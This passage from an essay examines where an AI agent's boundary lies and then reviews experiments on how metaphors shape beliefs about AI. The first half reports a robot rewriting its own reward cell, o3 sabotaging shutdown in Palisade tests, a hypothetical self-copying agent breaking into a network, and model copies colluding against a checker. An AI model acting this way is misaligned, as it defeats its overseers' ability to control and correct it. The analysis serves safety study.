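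The designers could redraw the loop so that the cell belongs to the environment. Writing to the cell then becomes an ordinary action with a reward of 1,000, and AIXI would choose it. But the new loop still leaves out the program that reads the cell, which the robot might also be able to change. Redrawing the loop again won't solve this, because the formula always assumes a $\pi$ that nothing in the environment can change.

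Whether a robot would do this depends on what it plans for. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that predict the result of each plan and score it by their current rule. If that rule counts collected litter, writing 1,000 into the cell scores zero because it collects none. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this safeguard removes the agent's reason to get around it, which other safeguards leave in place.

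The designers still have to state the rule correctly. A robot that counts pieces could tear one newspaper into fifty. An agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences could give them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

### Three ways to define a boundary

Garrabrant later developed Cartesian frames, which make the choice of boundary explicit. A frame lists what the agent can do, what the environment can do, and which outcome follows from each combination.

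| | Arm works | Arm is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Program sends "lift" | Cup rises | Cup stays |
| Program sends "wait" | Cup stays | Cup stays |

An agent can ensure an outcome if one of its options produces it whatever the environment does. The program can ensure that the cup stays, but not that it rises. If we count the arm as part of the agent, all four combinations become the agent's options, and it can ensure either outcome. The cup and the arm are the same in both frames. The method shows exactly what follows from each boundary, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

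A Markov blanket is meant to be something one can find. It is a set of variables $b$ that separates the inside of a system, $x$, from the outside, $y$, in the sense that

$$p(x, y \mid b) = p(x \mid b)\,p(y \mid b)$$

Once you know $b$, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) gives the example of a cell membrane, which everything passing between the cell and its surroundings must cross. Alexei's screen and controller form a blanket around him. The litter robot's sensors and motors look like one too, but when the robot writes to its own reward cell, its actions change its insides without passing through its sensors.

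In 2022, Andrew Critch defined the boundary of a living system as what approximately separates its inside from the rest of the world. Some features of the boundary carry influence inwards and others carry it outwards, and the boundary and the inside together make decisions that maintain this arrangement. For example, a cell repairs its membrane and a country guards its border. By this standard, a language model in a datacenter is a doubtful case, because engineers do most of the work of keeping it separate from its surroundings.

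### Does the boundary belong to the thing or to the model of it?

Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of how cells, brains and other things persist, uses Markov blankets to mark where a thing ends. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this conflates two ideas. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply to them, explains their distinction between a "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is a pattern of independence in a scientist's model, and a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't establish that the thing being modeled has a Friston blanket.

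Whether the litter robot has a blanket can depend on which variables we model, even if the robot stays the same. Someone who models only its camera and motors will find a blanket around it, but may not find one after adding the weather, because a hot day can overheat the chip and change its calculations without acting through the camera.

The reply argues that both kinds of blanket are the same mathematical idea, applied once to static statistics and once to systems that change over time. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) likewise denies that the mathematics confuses a map with the territory. That may be right, but a modeller still has to decide which variables to include. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) take a middle position in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They argue that a scientist can start with a blanket that is merely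 convenient and refine the model until it supports definite claims about how the system works.

Critics also point out that many systems have more than one Markov blanket, and that flames and organisms constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that much of this criticism applies only to fixed blankets, and its method lets the boundary move.

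An imperfect boundary can still be useful. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, describes "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and an index of how far they fall short of a perfect blanket, which scores zero. Which leaks matter depends on the question. Heat leaking through the robot's case hardly affects a forecast of how much litter it will collect on a mild day, so the forecaster can ignore it, but write access to the reward cell could make the same forecast worthless.

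We have to draw the line somewhere, because anyone who asks what an AI system is trying to achieve must say which system they mean.

### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Their argument depends on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily, and trusting its contents without checking.

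Some AI agents depend on their notes as much as Otto does. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the test program preserved its hidden reasoning between actions. If the stored reasoning is part of the agent, the two set-ups tested different agents, and ARC Prize and OpenAI's disagreement over how to test fairly was partly about where the agent ends.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue against Clark and Chalmers that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. This objection matters less to an engineer, who mainly wants to predict what the agent will do. Someone who secretly edits the agent's notes can change its plans as surely as someone who edits its weights, so both the notes and the weights need protecting. A web page that the agent reads once and doubts does not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and is better treated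 as part of the environment.

### What counts as one AI

When someone talks to a chatbot, several things could be the one they are talking to.

| Candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The weights | They stay the same during a conversation, and the same weights behave very differently in different ones |
| A running copy on one machine | A conversation can move between machines in different states, and one machine can serve many conversations |
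| The model in one conversation (a "virtual instance") | The company may switch to another model halfway through |
| The conversation itself (a "thread") | Models with different abilities and plans may take turns in it |
| A character, such as Claude | It can appear in millions of conversations at once |
| The model with its tools and memory | It is unclear which tools to include |

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the thread as what we talk to, because it lasts as long as the conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the use of the same weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and he considers that too little to make a single mind.

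*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defends the virtual instance by looking at how the models work. For every token it processes, a model stores numbers that it can look up when predicting later tokens. These stored numbers link each prediction to the earlier text. After 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, has $8 \times 80 \times 100 = 64{,}000$ such links available for its next prediction. The links can carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found that it had represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

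Suppose the company switches models after the words "His hunger". The new model gets the text but not the stored numbers, and may plan to write "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation contains two successive minds (if it contains any). When the conversation moves to another machine running the same model, that machine usually rebuilds the stored numbers from the transcript, and with them the plan to write "rabbit". This makes the same model a better candidate than the thread, but it also supports Birch a little, because if the transcript and the weights are enough to recreate the plan, the connection he called thin contains everything needed to do so.

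The characters a model plays are a serious alternative. Christina Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from librarian to demon, and recorded their internal activity. It took four directions in that activity to account for 70% of the variation between roles in one model and 19 in another. A character's values and manner can stay the same from one conversation to the next, so Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates, a character within one conversation and a character across all of a model's conversations.

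According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a user can recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which AI entity produced it, or how many did. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two systems might have the same functional self and still count separately when we ask whose welfare matters.

### Kulveit's aspen grove

Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk seems to be an individual, since felling one leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth. Conversations are like the trunks, and the model they share is like the roots. Kulveit also considers larger units, such as a family of models that a company keeps updating under one name, or all leading AI systems together.

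The comparison helps break the habit of assuming one mind per body, but it is misleading about how the parts are connected. Aspen trunks can share water through their roots, whereas two conversations with a chatbot normally exchange nothing while they run. In that respect, the conversations are more like cuttings from one tree planted in different gardens. Kulveit accepts that AI systems differ from plants and offers the comparison mainly to improve people's intuitions.

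Lawyers need to know how many AIs they are dealing with. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Models from other companies join in, and the group breaks into a defence contractor's network. Arbel and his colleagues suggest counting AIs by their goals, using the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes won't deter Betty. If both are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one is useless, and the law should treat them as a single agent.

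It will often be hard to tell whether copies of an AI system share the same goals, because they can behave alike while pursuing different ones. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose companies that AI systems would run and named people would own. An AI manager that shared control with an AI whose goals differed from its own could lose the company's money and computing power. They expect this risk to sort AI systems into groups with common goals without anyone having to solve the philosophical problem of what counts as one system, though it would only work on systems that plan ahead and need the resources.

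### Preserving which self?

An AI system that acts to preserve itself will do different things depending on what it treats as itself.

| Event | If the AI is the weights | If it is one conversation | If it is a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user deletes a chat | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| The company deletes the weights after training another model to play the same character | Ends | Ends | Continues |
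| Someone steals a copy of the weights | Now exists in two places | Doesn't escape | May appear somewhere new |

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this can reassure a model only if what it wants to preserve is in the weights. A model may also want to be the one who achieves its goals. A climber who wants to reach the top of Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend gets there, and a model might likewise want to help a user itself.

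There is some evidence about what models treat as themselves. In Palisade Research's initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it resisted less if the instruction referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The models could equally have been continuing a story, because the added sentence resembles a line from one about a machine fighting for its life.

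### Cooperating with itself

Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. A real fight is difficult because one brain controls both hands and knows what each will do. If a company uses one copy of a model to check another, the copies might cooperate in a similar way, though two copies in separate conversations share much less information about their moves than two hands do.

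They could still cooperate by reasoning about their likeness. Suppose two copies of Emmy, in separate rooms, each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both do and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets 5. If the copies make the same choice with probability $p$, an Emmy who treats her own choice as evidence of her copy's expects $3p$ from cooperating and $p + 5(1-p)$ from refusing. Cooperating is better when

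$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because her choice has no effect in the other room. She gains a point or two by refusing, whatever the other copy does. Demski and Garrabrant connect the dispute to where Emmy's boundary is drawn. She controls both choices if "Emmy" means the program that both robots run, but only her own if it means one robot.

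Copies of a model may also have different incentives. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes training in which Claude and GPT take turns writing one response and share a single reward, which gives two different models a reason to cooperate. Two copies of one model could receive separate rewards and have no such reason. A company that wants an independent checker therefore has to consider how it trained the two systems as well as whether their weights match.

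Developers may also influence which boundary a model acts on. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* reports a finding by Raymond Douglas and colleagues that describing a model's identity to it in different ways can change how it behaves and what it says about itself.

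## How metaphors change what people believe about AI

If describing a model's identity to it differently can change how it behaves, describing AI differently to people might change what they believe about it. But someone who calls AI a thief probably disliked it before choosing the word. To find out whether a metaphor changes a judgement or only expresses one, researchers have to assign metaphors to people at random.

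### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and half that it was "a virus infecting" it. Both versions gave the same statistics. The students wrote down what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms, such as better schools or more jobs.

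Four more experiments, with different people, tested what had caused the difference.

| How people met the word | What they chose | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the first sentence | A solution | 71% | 54% |
| In a separate task, finding a synonym for it | A solution | 64% | 65% |
| Once, in the first sentence | A topic to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| Once, in the last sentence | A topic to investigate | 31% | 36% |

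Thinking about beasts before reading the report made no difference, so the word had an effect only when it described crime. It also had to appear early in the report, presumably because readers used it to interpret what followed. Few people noticed its influence. In the first experiment, only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found an effect even when people chose from a list of solutions.

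Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, then ran four experiments, one in Dutch, and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem". In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, they scored preferences from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Reading any version of the text had a much larger effect, moving the average from 0.75 to 1.15 in an earlier experiment.

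Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had rated one of the listed solutions, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. When they counted it as reform, the beast metaphor again made people favour enforcement, by 34.0% to 29.6%. This is weak evidence, because the same data showed the opposite effect when they counted it as enforcement.

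Their new experiment without that option is better evidence. They asked 521 people to choose between police patrols and school reform, and 61.0% chose patrols after reading about a beast, compared with 53.4% after reading about a virus. The number of readers for each changed answer is

$$\frac{1}{0.610 - 0.534} \approx 13$$

whereas in the first experiment of 2011 it was between five and six. The 2011 paper had reported that the metaphor mattered more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the new experiment, the gap between the parties was 22 points, almost three times as large as the effect of the metaphor.

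*A German-language replication study* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) repeated the original experiment with 115 German students and graduates. The effect appeared among people who clearly favoured one approach, but it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included the 26% who gave equal weight to both. Together, these studies suggest that a single metaphor has a small effect on opinions about crime, and perhaps none in some versions of the text. Most people had opinions about crime before they read about Addison, but they may know less about AI, which could make their views on it easier to influence.

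### Twelve thousand comparisons

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like …" and give a reason. They surveyed about 1,000 new people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the US population. After removing unusable answers, including some that closely resembled ChatGPT's, they had 11,790 metaphors.

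To sort these answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups, and the researchers merged similar groups until 20 remained. They then added any leftover answer that was close enough to one of the 20. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Another 4% compared AI to a genie, 1% to a god and about 0.5% (57 people) to a thief.

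They measured human-likeness through pronouns. For "AI is a teacher", a language model estimates how likely it is that "he" or "she" would stand in place of "AI", and how likely "it" would be:

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he or she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

If the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, $A$ would be log 3, or about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as human-like. For warmth and competence, they calculated how close each answer's list of numbers was to the lists for words such as "friendly" or "capable", and how far it was from the lists for their opposites.

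Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer to a computer or a search engine.

The scores are crude. "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and a "forever friend" who "cant get up and leave" as cold. Such errors matter less in an average of a thousand answers. The fall in competence scores is harder to interpret, because computers and search engines score higher on competence than friends do. Someone who switched from "computer" to "friend" would lower the average even if they thought AI was as capable as before.

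### Metaphors and trust

Cheng and colleagues also asked how much people trusted AI and whether they were willing to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. The same additions raised the figure for willingness to use AI from 10% to 18%. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warm or competent trusted it more, and so did people who compared it to a god or a brain. Those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

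The metaphors may not have influenced trust at all. People who already trust AI may choose friendlier comparisons, or good experiences with AI may lead people both to trust it and to choose those comparisons.

| Experience | Call AI a friend | Use another metaphor | Share who trust AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 40 | 80% |
| Bad | 20 | 80 | 30% |

Of the 80 people who call AI a friend, 48 + 6 = 54 trust it, or 68%. Of the other 120, 32 + 24 = 56 do, or 47%. A survey would find a 21-point gap even though the metaphor caused none of it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions, since each person took part only once. They also asked for the metaphor first, which may have influenced the later answers about trust.

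### Giving people a description of an AI system

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told participants that a travel-booking bot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. They assigned these descriptions at random and gave a control group no description. One of five hired workers played the bot, without knowing which description the participant had read.

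In the first study, with 140 people, those who expected a toddler or a teenager were more willing to keep using the bot than those who expected an executive or a professional, averaging 4.25 and 3.42 respectively on a five-point scale. The words in the conversations showed no significant differences, so the descriptions probably changed how people judged much the same service. Khadpe and colleagues explain that people compare what they get with what they expected. But the "bot" worked as well as a person, so it easily exceeded what anyone would expect of a toddler. A poor system might gain less from a modest description.

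A modest description also makes people less interested in trying a system. Among 80 people who read the descriptions but never used the bot, interest in trying it averaged 2.95 when it was described as an executive or a professional and 1.5 when it was described as a toddler or a teenager. A company that wants customers therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even if some of them are disappointed later.

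In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of language models in general. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to four groups. Three groups each watched a five-minute video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. Everyone then rated on a seven-point scale how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

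| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities and others such as free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned five of the capacities, but the overall effect remained when the researchers excluded those five. People had evidently drawn further conclusions from the comparison. Still, most people doubted that language models have feelings, even after watching the companion video.

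People who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than people who watched the companion video did (4.77 versus 4.31). But in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, people who compared AI to a friend tended to trust it more. The video result is a good reason not to read the survey as evidence that friendly metaphors create trust.

The effect on mental capacities appeared again in an August 2025 study of 604 people. This time, participants also answered factual questions using an AI system's replies, some of which contradicted themselves. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on the contradictory replies, so a description can affect how people use AI as well as what they say about it.

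Experience with a particular AI system may limit how much a description changes what people believe about it. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, invited people at fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jackie. Some first read that Jackie "thinks" and has a "deep mind and emotion", while others read that it "computes" without any mind. The first description made people slightly more willing to see Jackie as someone they could feel in tune with, but no more likely to think that it could inspire or improve them. Most people remained sceptical whichever description they read.

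### How metaphors enter law

These experiments measured beliefs, trust and use, not opinions about AI policy. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI describes how metaphors may affect policy. It sorts 55 analogies into those about what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, and its side effects. Each analogy draws attention to different problems. Officials who call AI a product will think of product safety rules, which may miss risks that arise during development. Those who call it a weapon will think of treaties and the spread of arms.

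Maas describes five stages at which a metaphor can matter. It can influence which technologies people invent and fund, which experts study them, which issues politicians take up, which remedies they consider, and how legislators and judges treat the technology. For example, calling electric vehicles "computers on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its electric car.

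At the last stage, a metaphor can have legal force. Judges, especially in common-law countries, often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. This takes less effort than writing new law, and people can agree that two cases are alike without agreeing on the principle behind them. In the United States, Section 230 of a 1996 law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot might get some of this protection if courts treat it as a kind of search engine, but might not if they treat it as a creator of content.

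Most of this evidence is historical examples, and it has the same weakness as the survey. People with a stake in the outcome choose the metaphor that suits them. Social media firms, for instance, resisted the label "media companies" because of the rules that might come with it. When a metaphor succeeds, the power of the people promoting it may therefore explain the outcome as much as the metaphor itself does.

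### A collage tool or an art inspector?

Artists who sued the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called such systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training images. Defenders replied that the systems are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If a generator makes collages, its output contains pieces of other people's work, but if it only measures pictures, training it might be fair use or fall outside copyright altogether.

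The collage comparison depends on a claim about storage that anyone can check. The original Stable Diffusion file was about 4 gigabytes, and its developers trained it on roughly 2 billion images:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{images}} = 2\ \text{bytes per image}$$

Even a small thumbnail takes up thousands of bytes, so the file cannot contain usable copies of most of the images, though it may contain a few. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried to recover 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in the training data, and got close copies of about a hundred.

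The inspector comparison does not account for those copies. Its phrase "every measurement" is also a problem, because a complete list of the colours at every point of a picture is a copy of the picture. Like Satya Nadella's comparison of training to reading, it leaves out the copying that developers do before training. A court can consider that copying, the few memorised images and the typical output separately, without deciding which comparison is better overall.

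### Three remedies

Melanie Mitchell worries that words such as "learning" encourage people to treat AI as a mind, and one proposal is to avoid human terms. Chen and colleagues partly tested this approach with videos. People who watched a video presenting language models as machines or tools did not attribute fewer mental capacities to them than people who saw no video. Plain descriptions may therefore avoid strengthening people's belief in machine minds without reducing the belief they already have.

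The choice of replacement matters too. Cheng and colleagues suggest "tool" as a more accurate term than "genie" or "god", partly to prevent excessive trust. Yet in the first video experiment, the tool group trusted the models' output most. "Machine" looks like a better choice, because the machine video made people more careful with contradictory replies. But no replacement is perfectly neutral. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that "problem", the literal word used in the crime studies, also differs from "beast" in vividness. Similarly, replacing "learns" with "adjusts its weights" makes a sentence more technical as well as less human.

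Another remedy is to use several metaphors at once. Maas recommends asking which other comparisons were possible, what each leaves out, and what kind of regulation each supports. This works well for image generators, because each side's comparison draws attention to facts that the other omits. In the crime experiments, though, a metaphor in the last sentence had no effect, so a second metaphor may do little if people have already used the first to make sense of the subject.

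The third is to state where a comparison fails. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a bot described in impressive terms could tell users early on that it is still learning. Being aware of a metaphor doesn't seem to protect people from its influence. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from three experiments on crime, people who remembered whether they had read "beast" or "virus" were influenced about as much as those who had forgotten. But people can remember a word without knowing why it misleads, so an explicit warning could still help.

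The experiments described here gave each person only one description and didn't explain its limits, so they don't test the second and third remedies. Adding two groups to the video experiment would test them. One group would watch both the tool and companion videos, and the other would watch a companion video that ends by explaining how a chatbot differs from a friend.
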